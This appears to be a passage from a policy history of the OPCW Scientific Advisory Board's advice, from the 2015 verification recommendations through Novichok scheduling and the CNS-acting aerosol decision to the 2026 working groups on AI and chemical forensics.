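The group found a gap similar to the one Iraq had exposed at the IAEA. OPCW inspectors could check whether a state's declarations were correct, but the Convention had no provision for checking whether they were complete. Units of the Secretariat also held different information about the same country. The group recommended combining all the information into one picture of the state, using the IAEA as its model.

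The group was thus recommending something close to the approach that Russia was opposing in Vienna. One of its members, Valentin Rubaylo, worked at a state research institute in Moscow, though he did not represent the Russian government. The OPCW proposal was also more cautious than the IAEA's approach. It relied on published sources, not intelligence, and the OPCW would still have to base its conclusions on its own findings. The group hoped that published information would help reveal undeclared plants, but it did not clearly explain how this would work if staff could not use that information to draw conclusions.

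The questions about declarations concerned plants that make organic chemicals outside the Schedules. By April 2015, 80 states had declared 4,417 such plants, and the OPCW had inspected about 1,400. States disagreed about whether to declare plants that make mixtures containing little of a relevant chemical, or that use microbes instead of ordinary chemical reactions. The group recommended declaring them all, whatever the purity or process, but exempting categories of little concern, such as makers of methanol, urea, soap and food. Inspectors could then concentrate on plants that could easily switch to making scheduled chemicals. The group also wanted a closer look at plants that make very small amounts of highly potent drugs, such as opioids for anaesthesia, because their output might fall below the existing thresholds.

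### Who had to act

The OPCW announced that the Board had endorsed the report at its session of 8 to 12 June 2015. The Director-General replied on 28 August in the OPCW's *The Impact of Developments in Science and Technology* (2015), agreeing with the report. An annex stated who should carry out each of the 18 recommendations. The table shows six.

| Recommendation | Who had to act | Plan in August 2015 |
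|---|---|---|
| Add remote cameras, seals and sensors to the approved inspection equipment | Executive Council | Secretariat to make a proposal, drawing on its work in Syria |
| Use satellite images to plan investigations and challenge inspections | Secretariat | Consider an exercise in 2017 |
| Use published information routinely | Secretariat, in dialogue with states | Continue current uses and explore new ones |
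| Visit national authorities to review how they compile declarations | Secretariat, then Executive Council | Try it with volunteers before considering a programme for all |
| Exempt plants of little concern from declaration | Executive Council | Discuss a Secretariat proposal in the industry consultations first |
| Keep adding chemicals to the reference database | Executive Council | Secretariat to make regular proposals |

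Most of the 18 recommendations were for the Secretariat to carry out. On 5 October the Board's chairman, Christopher Timperley, briefed governments on four that needed their decision. His slides, *Recommendations on verification from the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB)* (2015), covered equipment, the rules for chemical plants and the database.

Governments showed more interest than before, but still not much. Representatives of 28 of the OPCW's 190 member states attended the Board's briefing in June, the highest number so far. The Board's trust fund had received no new money for a year and was down to about 25,000 euros.

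### Four recommendations traced

The recommendation on blood and urine samples has the clearest outcome. The group wanted the OPCW to give high priority to a network of designated laboratories for these samples. The Secretariat had already held five practice exercises between November 2009 and May 2015 and expected to begin proficiency tests in 2016. The Board's plan for such laboratories dated from 2007, so the 2015 report at most sped up a project that was already well advanced.

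The OPCW also followed up the advice on chemical forensics, which tries to trace a poison to its source or to how it was made. The group thought the science was not yet ready for use in verification and asked the Secretariat to monitor it, which was easy to accept because it required little more than that at first. The Director-General planned an expert workshop for 2016, and by 2018 the Board had a temporary working group on investigative science and technology.

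Progress was much slower on the reference database, which the Board had wanted to expand since 2000. In 2015 the verification group still found relevant substances missing, including some breakdown products of scheduled chemicals. Investigators of an alleged attack might need these data, but additions required the Council's approval. The Secretariat was working on making that approval easier to get.

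The meaning of "production by synthesis" was also still unsettled. The Board had first advised on the phrase in 1999, and in 2012 it recommended that it cover any process designed to form a chemical. In 2015 the verification group found that states were still applying different rules. The Director-General promised guidance on declarations, but it was up to the Council to decide on the exemptions that might have made a broader rule acceptable to industry.

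The Director-General's note contains plans for using remote monitoring, satellite images and published information, but it is not evidence that inspectors changed how they worked. Not all of these ideas began with the group. Inspectors had already used remote monitoring in Syria, an advisory panel had criticised the Secretariat in 2011 for making so little use of published information, and the Director-General had suggested visits to national authorities in an earlier address. The group often gave outside support to work that the staff already wanted to do or had begun.

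### What publication changed

Because the OPCW publishes its Scientific Advisory Board's advice, anyone can read what the experts recommended in 2015, what the Director-General replied, and how often the Board had given the same advice before. SAGSI's advice to the IAEA is private, so outsiders have to infer its influence on the state-level concept from a former chairman's recollections and one report from 1997. Publication also lets governments see delays and ask, for example, why the database still has gaps after 15 years.

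These two cases do not suggest that publication makes advice more likely to be adopted. The IAEA applied the concept it had been advised on privately to most of its member states despite strong opposition, while some of the OPCW Board's published advice went more than a decade without being adopted. Adoption seems to depend more on who had to make the decision. IAEA staff could write state-level approaches themselves, but OPCW staff needed the Council's approval to expand the database or exempt plants. Publication might still help when governments have to approve a change, because they are unlikely to approve advice they have not seen. Two organisations with such different treaties are too few to settle the question.

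The OPCW report weakens one argument for secrecy, that experts will hold back if outsiders can read what they write. The group wrote that the Secretariat's main verification database was hard to use and that staff had to retype inspection results into it. It also insisted on an independent review of the missions to Syria, because most of the staff involved would leave by the end of 2015 or soon afterwards. These are management failures, however, and a state that wanted to cheat would learn little from them. SAGSI's members may know which measurements are weak at which type of plant, and the case for keeping that secret is much stronger. But the governments that objected in 2012 only wanted to know which facts about a country would count, who would weigh them and where the information came from. SAGSI could have published its advice on those points without helping anyone evade an inspection.

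## 2014 to 2023: riot control agents, new nerve agents, investigations and toxins at the OPCW

In June 2013, the OPCW's Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board which chemicals are riot control agents. The Board answered within a year, and no government had to vote on the answer. In 2018 it advised on a new kind of nerve agent, and states then changed the Schedules for the first time. States took 18 years to reach a decision on the Board's findings about chemicals that knock people out, and ten states opposed that decision.

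### A list of riot control agents

The Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it, and every state must declare the chemicals it holds for riot control. The Convention does not list these chemicals. It defines a riot control agent as any chemical not on a Schedule that rapidly causes irritation or disabling physical effects which disappear soon after exposure ends, but it does not specify how soon. By June 2013 states had declared 14 chemicals, and the Director-General wanted a reference list to help them declare correctly.

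The Secretariat drafted a list of candidate riot control agents from the declared chemicals, earlier work by the Board, and a survey of chemicals that were on sale or that researchers had studied. The Director-General then asked the Board whether the list was up to date, whether its criteria were sound, whether others were needed, and which chemicals to add or delete. The Board suggested 13 more candidates, which eventually brought the total to 60. *Advice from the Scientific Advisory Board*, by Timperley, Forman and colleagues, describes how the Board screened them. The Secretariat told Board members which chemicals had been declared, but not by which states.

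A chemical had to meet every part of the definition. Chloropicrin failed at once because it is on Schedule 3. For most of the others, the question was whether the effects wear off. Members read the published toxicology and excluded any that could do irreversible harm. Adamsite failed, as it had in 1999, along with two other chemicals that authorities had once used against rioters. CS, probably the most common tear gas, passed, and so did pepper spray.

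The Board reached these results by assuming that police would release each chemical outdoors, at low concentration, among people who could walk away. In a closed room with a blocked exit, the same chemical can cause permanent injury or death. The evidence was also limited. A British inquiry had recommended testing such chemicals almost as strictly as new drugs, but toxicologists had not done this for many of the candidates.

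Seventeen chemicals qualified as riot control agents. The Secretariat sent the list to states in the OPCW's *Declaration of Riot Control Agents* (2014), dated 1 May, ten and a half months after the request. In March 2017 the Director-General asked the Board to check the list against newer research. The Board kept the same 17 and added a second list of 43 chemicals that do not qualify and that states should not declare.

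The lists are not binding because neither the Council nor the Conference adopted them, but the Director-General encouraged states to consult them when reviewing their policies. The advice led to official guidance, but its effect on states' behaviour is unknown. Timperley and colleagues do not mention any state that changed its declaration as a result.

### New nerve agents: from Salisbury to the Board's advice

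On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England, and his daughter. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was very probably implicated, which Russia denied. At Britain's request an OPCW team took samples, and several designated laboratories confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly. It was one of the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that former Soviet chemists say the Soviet Union began developing in the 1970s.

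No Novichok was on a Schedule. Using one as a weapon was already illegal, because the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, whether or not a Schedule lists it. States also had to declare any programme to develop one as a weapon, and Britain accused Russia of failing to do so. But the routine declarations and inspections for Schedule 1 chemicals did not cover laboratories that made Novichoks for permitted purposes, such as research on protection. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, write that Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations to protect intelligence sources and avoid advertising a new class of weapon.

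*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the Board had discussed these agents in 2011, but that no action followed. Kelle worked at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019. Several publications contained chemical structures for the agents, but the structures contradicted one another and nobody could verify them.

On 30 April 2018 the Director-General asked the Board for advice on new types of nerve agent, starting from the chemicals it had looked at in 2011. Two days later he asked states for information. Tang and Curty (2019) report in *Briefing to States Parties* that 12 members volunteered for the work and that the Director-General wanted delegations briefed before the Council met on 11 July. The Board's response is dated 3 July, 64 days after the request. Three days earlier, a couple in nearby Amesbury had fallen ill after finding a discarded perfume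 bottle containing the same agent. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

Some members came from institutions closely connected to the dispute. Timperley, the Board's chair, came from Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, near Salisbury. Valentin Rubaylo came from the Moscow institute whose branch at Shikhany had, according to the former Soviet chemists, developed the Novichoks. Because the Board had members from both countries, neither government could easily dismiss it as working for the other.

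The OPCW has not published the response. It is missing from the OPCW's list of Board documents, although the list includes the next two papers in the same numbered series. A public summary of about a page appears in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019). According to this summary, the Board identified the relevant families of chemicals and found no established peaceful use for them and almost no information on their toxicity.

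The Board recommended giving inspectors detectors, protective equipment, training and medical treatment suited to the new agents, and giving laboratories reference samples and data. It urged states to supply the samples and data in a way that would not help anyone make the agents. It also recommended considering whether to change the Schedules. The summary shows that the OPCW can publish the general direction of the Board's advice while withholding the chemistry.

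### Changing the Schedules in 600 days

The Board could do no more, because only a state can propose a change to the Schedules. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two large families of Novichoks. Russia proposed five groups of chemicals on 30 November. Two of these covered a small part of what the three countries had proposed. The third was a single additional Novichok, and the fourth consisted of carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth contained structurally different chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks.

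The simplified procedure in Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a deadline for almost every step. States that do not object are treated as agreeing with the Council's recommendation, even if it is to reject a proposal, so a state that wants the Conference to consider the proposal has to object.

| Step | Deadline | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State submits text | None | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
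| Director-General evaluates it | 60 days after receipt | 14 December (day 59) | 29 January 2019 (day 60) |
| Council makes recommendation | 90 days after receipt | 14 January 2019 (day 90): adopt | 25 February (day 87): reject |
| States may object | 90 days after recommendation | Russia, 9 April (85 days) | Burundi, 9 April (43 days) |
| Conference decides | Next session | 27 November 2019: adopted | 27 November 2019: adopted in revised form |
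| Change takes effect | 180 days after notification, unless states choose another period | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

Costanzi and Koblentz date the joint proposal 25 October, but Kelle's date of 16 October fits the deadlines better because it puts the Council's meeting exactly on day 90. Kelle gives 20 June 2020 as the date of entry into force, but the date in the OPCW's official text (2019) is 7 June.

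The change took effect 600 days after the first text was submitted on 16 October 2018. The Council took 90 days to make its recommendation, and Russia objected 85 days later. The Conference decided after another 232 days, the Director-General notified states 13 days after that, and the 180-day waiting period followed. Without an objection, the procedure would have taken about 360 days, so the objection added roughly eight months. In total, 826 days, or two years and three months, passed between the poisoning and the new rules, including 226 days before any state submitted a text.

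States negotiated during the extra months. The Council had rejected the Russian package largely because the Secretariat judged that the fifth group did not meet the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1. In April 2019 Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the three sponsors of the joint proposal refused. Several states, including Syria, suggested that the Board draft a compromise. The Secretariat replied that only states could make such proposals, which kept the Board out of the negotiation. In September Russia dropped the fifth group. At the Conference no delegation asked to speak, and the chair adopted both proposals together. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), an eyewitness report, records spontaneous applause.

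States must now declare any plant that makes the listed agents, and inspectors visit it. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt. The Secretariat expected little effect on declarations, because it knew of no commercial use for the chemicals. The delay may have mattered more, because states do not have to declare a site that they demolished before the change took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia had announced the demolition of the Shikhany centre in April 2018.

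The clearest effect on inspection methods is in the reference database. The Board recommended adding data on the new agents, and the Council approved additions in March 2021 and March 2022. Laboratories can now compare a suspicious sample with validated measurements. The Board had been asking for data on unscheduled chemicals since 2000, with little success. Scheduling the new agents probably removed the usual reason for hesitation.

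A chemical closely related to those on a Schedule can still fall outside it. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. OPCW tests found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on any Schedule. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April 2020 that gaps remained, particularly where the new Schedule named a single compound instead of its whole family.

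### Chemicals that act on the brain

In 2002 Russian forces used an aerosol of knock-out chemicals to end the siege of a Moscow theatre. The siege left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement reported in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. Such chemicals, which include the powerful painkiller fentanyl, act on the central nervous system. The Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", but its negotiators left "law enforcement" undefined as part of a compromise, which left open whether police could legally release such an aerosol.

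The Board first commented in its 2003 survey of science, rather than in answer to a specific question. It thought researchers were unlikely to find a compound of this type that was safe enough. The problem is the small gap between a dose that makes someone unconscious and a dose that kills. If the lethal dose is ten times the dose that puts a person to sleep, and people near a vent inhale 12 times as much as people at the back of the room, then releasing just enough to put those at the back to sleep will kill those near the vent. People also differ in sensitivity, and police who want everyone unconscious within seconds will release more than they need for most of them.

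Later reviews did not change this view. By 2018 the Board considered the technical discussion "exhausted" and saw no value in returning to it. It had also concluded that these chemicals are not riot control agents, because they do more than irritate the senses and their effects do not reliably wear off. That conclusion did not settle whether the treaty allows their use in law enforcement, since the treaty does not explicitly limit law enforcement to riot control agents.

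Some governments took up the legal question. Australia introduced the term "CNS-acting chemicals" in 2014 because it thought the older word "incapacitants" was hindering the debate. In 2017, 39 states published a joint paper, and in October 2019 a draft decision went to the Council. In its reply, quoted in slides by Dando (2020), Russia called for an "extensive study" that would first clarify the rules on riot control agents and agree on definitions. The Council recommended a decision in March 2021, and the Conference adopted it on 1 December by 85 votes to 10.

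The decision, the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), establishes that releasing these chemicals as an aerosol is not a legitimate law enforcement purpose. It does not cover other permitted uses, such as medicine. Its preamble repeats the Board's finding that such chemicals "can have a very low safety margin when delivered as an aerosol". The Board had said three years earlier that there was nothing more to discuss, but the decision requires it to keep the subject under review and report on it at least before every review conference.

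According to the OPCW (2021), 52 states sponsored the decision. But only 85 of the 193 members (44 percent) voted for it, and 98 voted neither for nor against. Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision contradicted the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He put the number of such substances at about 10,000, many of them used in farming and medicine. The decision prohibits a way of using the chemicals and leaves their production and sale alone, which weakens this objection. The lack of a list is still a practical difficulty for inspectors, and the decision gives them no new powers to inspect or require declarations. The Board had separately advised the Secretariat to prepare to investigate alleged attacks with these chemicals and to add data on them to the database.

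### Investigators and laboratories

By 2017 OPCW teams were investigating chemical attacks in Syria, which the organisation's founders had hardly planned for. Samples from these investigations might later serve as evidence of who was responsible. The Board's working group on investigative science, led by the Australian chemist Veronica Borrett, had a two-year mandate and met four times between February 2018 and November 2019. Its subject became more urgent in June 2018, four months after its first meeting, when states gave the OPCW the task of identifying the perpetrators of attacks in Syria.

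In June 2019, before the final report, the Board recommended that the Director-General consider appointing a forensic adviser and that relevant staff receive forensic training. It also wanted written instructions for collecting, labelling, handling and storing samples to follow best forensic practice, so that nobody could later claim that a sample had been mixed up or tampered with. It proposed using mission training scenarios to test whether sampling and detection equipment would work in the field.

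The Secretariat could do all of this on its own authority. But changes to staff training and internal instructions leave little public record, so it is hard to tell how much investigators changed their practice. The larger proposals have a clearer record. The final report is dated December 2019, and nine months later the Board asked the Director-General to consider all its recommendations, according to the OPCW (2020). The Board drew particular attention to two proposals for new working groups, one of them on tracing where chemicals come from. The group on this subject first met officially in March 2024, more than four years after the report, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2024).

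A working group on biotoxins, which are poisons made by living organisms, started sooner. The summary of its first meeting is dated May 2021, and its final report April 2023. Biotoxins are difficult for chemical laboratories to identify because they vary so much. Ricin is a large protein, while saxitoxin, which accumulates in shellfish, is a small molecule, so a laboratory needs different methods for each. Both are on Schedule 1, but the OPCW had no official test of whether a laboratory could find them reliably, only practice exercises, which it began organising in 2016.

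In January 2024 the Secretariat acted on this advice by announcing a trial proficiency test for saxitoxin. The OPCW (2024) gave two reasons: laboratories had improved during the exercises, and the Board and its working group had recommended the test. It began in August 2024, 16 months after the group's report. In February 2025 the Secretariat announced a second trial.

Laboratories took part voluntarily, and the results did not affect their status as designated laboratories. The OPCW (2025) described the first trial as a first step towards an official test. Testing for blood and urine samples developed in a similar way, from practice exercises to tests and eventually to designation. The exercises on toxins began five years before the working group, so its advice probably sped up a project that the OPCW Laboratory already wanted.

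### Why some advice moved states

The Board's report for the 2018 review conference is dated 30 April 2018, the same day as the request about nerve agents. Its advice covered, among other topics, Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in very large quantities, and Kelle notes that this included possible changes to the Schedules. The same treaty procedure was available as for the nerve agents, but by June 2019 states had discussed no proposal in response. The table compares this case with the others.

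| Advice | Triggering event | Who had to act | Sponsor states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot control agents | None | Secretariat | Not needed | Non-binding list, ten and a half months after the request |
| New nerve agents | Salisbury, 2018 | Conference | Three, then Russia | New Schedule entries in force 25 months after the request |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | None | States, by making a proposal | None | No proposal discussed by June 2019 |
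| Aerosols that act on the brain | Moscow, 2002 | Conference | 52 | Decision 18 years after the first finding |
| Biotoxin tests | No single event | Secretariat | Not needed | First trial 16 months after the report |

The advice on Schedule 3 did not get far even though a procedure was ready, so a procedure alone was clearly not enough. But once a state had submitted a proposal, the deadlines in Article XV prevented delay. No such timetable applied to the aerosols, and opponents could ask for more study.

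Sponsors mattered whenever governments had to decide, because a recommendation that no state takes up is not acted on. Where the Secretariat could act alone, neither an event nor a sponsor was necessary. *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024), an unsigned blog post, similarly distinguishes advice for operational needs, which can take effect immediately, from advice that needs a decision by states. It adds that few formal decisions in the Board's history have adopted its advice outright.

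Specific questions did more to help the Board give advice than to get its advice adopted. The Board answered the five questions on riot control agents in less than a year and the request on nerve agents in 64 days. Both answers were usable, whereas a general survey of science leaves readers to work out what they should do.

For the nerve agents, it was largely events that led to the change in the Schedules, and the Board supplied the wording. What scientists could verify about Novichoks had hardly changed between 2011, when the Board's discussion led to nothing, and 2018. Governments also raised the idea of changing the Schedules before they had any advice. Guatemala mentioned it on 4 April 2018, and on 18 April Russia recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision. The Director-General asked the Board for advice 12 days later. The Board's finding that the chemicals had no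 established peaceful use probably made agreement easier, because it showed that industry had little to lose. But the United States and its partners could have written their proposal without it.

The sceptical view explains the other cases less well. No crisis led to the list of riot control agents. The theatre siege was far deadlier than Salisbury, yet it led to no decision for 19 years, so an event, like advice, can achieve little without sponsors. The wording of the 2021 decision also mattered. The sponsors needed a reason to treat fentanyl differently from tear gas, and a way to describe the chemicals without threatening medicine. The Board's work on safety margins and the definition of riot control agents gave them much of this, years before they had the votes.

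## 2024 to 2026: the OPCW's working groups on chemical forensics and AI

In January 2024, another temporary working group of the Scientific Advisory Board began studying what the impurities in a sample can reveal about how it was made. A further group began studying artificial intelligence (AI) in January 2025. Both reported in spring 2026, too recently for much of their advice to have changed how inspectors work. But the AI group is a rare example of an existing verification body taking expert advice on AI, and its members, sponsors and reasoning are public.

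### How the AI group came about

The Board had been following AI for more than a decade. According to the group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), the Board noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012, discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in 2022. In 2023 it recommended that the OPCW monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely. The Director-General convened ten AI experts in April 2024. The Board recommended a working group at its session in May (OPCW, 2025), and in July the Director-General told the Executive Council that there would be one.

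The group had a one-year mandate. Its terms of reference asked for the state of the art, and the progress likely in the near future, in six technical areas:

- planning how to make a chemical, including "retrosynthesis", which works backwards from the finished molecule to its ingredients;
- automated and remote production of chemicals;
- the quality, protection and reliability of data;
- predicting the properties and spectra of chemicals;
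- combining data from several sensors;
- simulation and training.

The Director-General also asked which AI applications were mature enough for the OPCW to use, and what signs might reveal AI misuse. The group held full meetings in April, June and September 2025, met online every two weeks from March to November, and heard 26 presentations. The OPCW announced the report on 11 March 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*.

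Publication came just under 22 months after the Board's recommendation. The group's mandate began about seven months after the recommendation and ended more than two months before publication.

### Reading declarations by machine

The most detailed of the group's 16 recommendations is about processing declarations. About 90 states submit them, in any of six languages, and they range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including printed and handwritten pages. Staff have to type this material in by hand, and the OPCW has yet to digitise much of its paper archive. As a result, the Secretariat lacks the structured data it needs to search for inconsistencies across countries and years.

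The group proposed a system modelled on one that the IAEA's safeguards department has begun to develop. Software would turn each declaration into machine-readable text and translate it into English. It would then extract the relevant figures into a database that staff could search by meaning as well as by keyword. An expert would check each record and edit it if necessary before approving it. The system would run on computers cut off from outside networks and log who had viewed, checked or changed each record.

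The software must not correct even obvious mistakes in a declaration, a rule the IAEA calls the "as-declared" principle. A wrong figure may be a typing error or the inconsistency that inspectors are looking for, and only the state can say which.

With the figures in a database, staff could compare them automatically. One use the group suggested is finding "transfer discrepancies", where one state's declared exports of a listed chemical do not match its trading partner's declared imports. People would have to check the software's readings first, because if most discrepancies were false, the OPCW would have little basis for questioning governments about them. Suppose states declare 1,000 transfers, each reported by both the exporter and the importer, and the software misreads one figure in a hundred. About 20 of the 1,000 pairs will contain an error. If states really disagree about only five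 transfers, staff will see about 25 discrepancies, four out of five of them caused by misreadings.

A state that leaves a secret plant out of every declaration creates no inconsistency for even the best software to detect, unless another state declares having traded with it. Anomaly detection therefore helps mainly to check that declarations are correct, and much less to check that they are complete, which was the gap the verification group had identified in 2015. The AI group asked the Secretariat to review its verification practices and identify where anomaly detection, satellite images and other published data would help, but did not specify a method.

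The Secretariat could probably introduce most of this on its own authority, since it changes how staff process information that states already provide. The group still wanted states to be fully informed about any use of AI and the safeguards around it. It advised starting with a pilot on a small set of declarations and setting an error rate above which staff would have to review the system.

### Predicted spectra and new staff

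Laboratories identify a chemical partly by its spectrum, the pattern it produces in an instrument such as a mass spectrometer. They compare this pattern with that of a pure sample or with an entry in a reference database. If the database has no matching entry, the analysis can stall.

AI models offer two ways around this. A forward model predicts a molecule's spectrum from its structure, so a laboratory could generate entries for millions of compounds that nobody has made. An inverse model proposes structures that might have produced a measured spectrum. The group recommended that the Secretariat evaluate existing models, develop its own where necessary, and work with its designated laboratories to find the most promising ones.

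This could help fill the long-standing gaps in the reference database, because predicting a spectrum does not require any government to hand over a sample. But a predicted spectrum is weaker evidence than a measured one. The laboratory can use a match with a prediction to identify what the substance might be, but chemists would still need a pure sample to confirm it. It would not be safe to accuse a state of using a chemical weapon on the basis of the prediction alone.

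As with several earlier groups, some of the advice supported work the OPCW's staff had already started. The OPCW's AI Research Challenge, launched in 2024, selected four projects on chemical identification and forensics, according to the organisation's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025).

The group also recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers, which the IAEA's safeguards department already has. Without such staff, the OPCW would have to rely on vendors to judge whether their own products worked. Hotchkiss and Mousannif, in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides on the report, list reducing "external dependency" as one reason for recruiting. The group thought that five to ten of the OPCW's existing specialists should have advanced training as well, because a chemist is more likely than a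 programmer to notice when an answer makes no chemical sense.

Other recommendations cover a secure chatbot for inspectors, simulated plants for training, and a list of signs that someone may be misusing AI to make weapons. The group also suggested that the Secretariat use AI to explore possible new routes to chemical weapons, particularly from ingredients not on the Schedules. That could help inspectors prepare, but the results would be dangerous if they leaked.

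### An assessment that dates quickly

The group concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient" because AI is changing so fast. Its first recommendation was to continue monitoring, through regular reviews by staff, meetings of experts, focus groups under the Board, or some combination. The group did not specify how often these should happen. The terms of reference had left open whether the group itself should continue after its first year.

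An expert group rarely finds fault with its own format, and the argument is persuasive. Still, if the OPCW replaces working groups with continuous monitoring, the advice it gets may be more up to date but vaguer. The Board had followed AI for 12 years, mostly through workshops and general surveys, before a group with specific questions and a deadline proposed a system for handling declarations. Short assessments at fixed intervals, each with its own questions, would avoid some of this vagueness.

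The group used AI to write its report, and described how in an annex. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, combined members' contributions into draft text and kept track of successive drafts over several months. Nano Banana, an image generator, produced illustrations, which people then redrew or restyled. According to the group, human experts had the final say throughout, and people and AI together produced better work than either could have alone. It offered no measurements to support the second claim. The annex also does not show which passages a model drafted. Governments might reasonably want to know this, since the report advises them on whether to trust such models.

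### Tracing a chemical to its source

The chemical forensics group, which an earlier working group had recommended, took much longer to arrive.

| | Chemical forensics | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | December 2019 | May 2024 |
| Mandate began | January 2024 | January 2025 |
| Length of mandate | Two years | One year |
| Report published | April 2026 | March 2026 |
| Time from recommendation to report | Six years and four months | Just under 22 months |
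| Number of recommendations | 19 | 16 |

Political interest probably helped the AI group start faster. In October 2024 the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI and the Convention, with 190 participants from 46 member states. There was no comparable event on forensics, although OPCW investigators arguably needed forensics more urgently than AI.

The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), the group's report, distinguishes forensics from verification. Verification establishes whether a sample contains a banned chemical, and the answer is normally yes or no. Forensics then examines everything else in the sample, such as by-products, leftover ingredients and traces of a container. These can indicate which production method someone used, or whether samples from two attacks came from the same batch, though the answer is usually a probability.

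Suppose chemists can make a nerve agent by route A or route B. A laboratory has studied ten batches from each route and found a certain impurity in nine of the A batches and one of the B batches. Investigators then find the impurity in a sample from an attack. The impurity is nine times as likely under route A as under route B (0.9 divided by 0.1), so if the investigators had thought the two routes equally likely, they should now put the chance of route A at 90 percent.

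With only ten batches of each, though, a single batch can change the result substantially. If one more of the B batches had contained the impurity, the ratio would have fallen from 9 to 4.5, and the chance of route A would have fallen to 82 percent. Investigators would want far more than ten batches before naming a perpetrator, but these are hard to get because chemical attacks are rare and few laboratories can legally make the agents.

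The group's main proposal was therefore a database designed for forensics, with two linked parts. One would hold spectra from existing collections and new work. The other, a "knowledge hub", would hold information on production routes, the impurities typical of each, and where the data came from. The OPCW's existing reference database contains too little of this information. A validation group would set standards for new entries, as one already does for the existing database.

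Filling the database will be harder than designing it. Many states hesitate to share information about Schedule 1 chemicals, and details of how to make them could help others produce them. The group suggested joint exercises in which laboratories would generate data, and common rules for removing identifying details. These measures could hide which laboratory supplied a result, but they can't fully hide the production route, because that is what investigators want to recognise.

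Computer-generated data could fill some gaps. The group wanted laboratories to test whether AI can usefully predict spectra and impurities, and asked for any predicted entries in the database to be clearly labelled. Like the AI group, it recommended that the OPCW hire a data scientist.

Several other recommendations would change how investigators and laboratories work if the Secretariat adopted them. Sampling instructions would have to allow for forensic tests from the beginning, since inspectors may not be able to return to the site. Investigators would stay in contact with the laboratories during the analysis so that the laboratories did not spend time identifying the same chemical again. The OPCW Laboratory and its partners would agree on how to report uncertain results.

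Getting laboratories to take part may be difficult. The OPCW once added an optional trace sample to its regular proficiency tests, and few laboratories analysed it. The group thought more might do so if they had a realistic scenario, specific questions and enough time after the main test. It also suggested some form of recognition for those that did well.

### Advisers from the companies concerned

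Fifteen people from 14 countries served on the AI group, and only three were members of the Board. Eight worked at universities and two for military institutions. The other five worked for Google DeepMind, the consulting firm Accenture, Chemical.AI (which sells software for planning chemical synthesis), the American chemical data provider CAS, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, was a Board member employed by Accenture. Invited speakers included people from Google DeepMind, Chemical.AI, IBM and NVIDIA.

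Some of these employers had a commercial interest in the subject. The group recommended that the OPCW build or buy several AI systems, which a consulting firm or software company might hope to supply. It also recommended that the Secretariat keep a list of companies selling synthesis-planning software, with special attention to products anyone can use without verification. The Secretariat would inform these companies of the risks and encourage them to govern their products actively. Chemical.AI sells such software, and the proposal would not impose any obligations on it.

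This doesn't show that anyone steered the advice. The group adopted its recommendations by consensus, and most members had no obvious commercial stake. The OPCW also has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so voluntary measures may have been all the group could recommend. But the group deliberated in private, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone steered it.

The Board's rules on disclosing interests should help, but the AI report lists only members' employers, not their declarations of interest. Readers can't tell what the three Board members disclosed, or whether the 12 outside experts, who had most of the potential conflicts, had to disclose anything.

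Academic interests are harder to see. Keunhong Jeong, a Board member who was then at the Korea Military Academy, co-wrote at least four of the studies the report cites on predicting the properties and spectra of chemicals, including two on nerve agents. Few people have published on this subject, so Jeong was an obvious choice, but Jeong also had a reason to think well of the method.

Excluding company employees would have deprived the group of much of its knowledge of current AI systems. A less drastic option would be to invite them as speakers, as the group did with several, and keep them out of decisions about products like their own. Publishing a short declaration of interests for every member, including outside experts, would be easier still.

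The European Union and the United States paid for both groups. China hosted the AI group's second meeting in Shanghai, at a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS group of emerging economies. The week before, China and the OPCW had held a workshop there for 39 participants from 28 states, which used China's own system of AI governance as a case study. Support from rival powers probably made the AI group look less like any one country's project, but it also meant the work depended on countries with strong interests in how others regulate AI.

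### After the reports

The Board's first session after both reports was scheduled for 5 to 8 May 2026, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). Anne Bossée, who had chaired the forensics group, and Imee Su Martinez, who had chaired the Board and served on the AI group, could have explained the reports, but both left the Board when their terms ended in December 2025. By October 2026, the OPCW also had a new Director-General, the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior, who had not commissioned either group.

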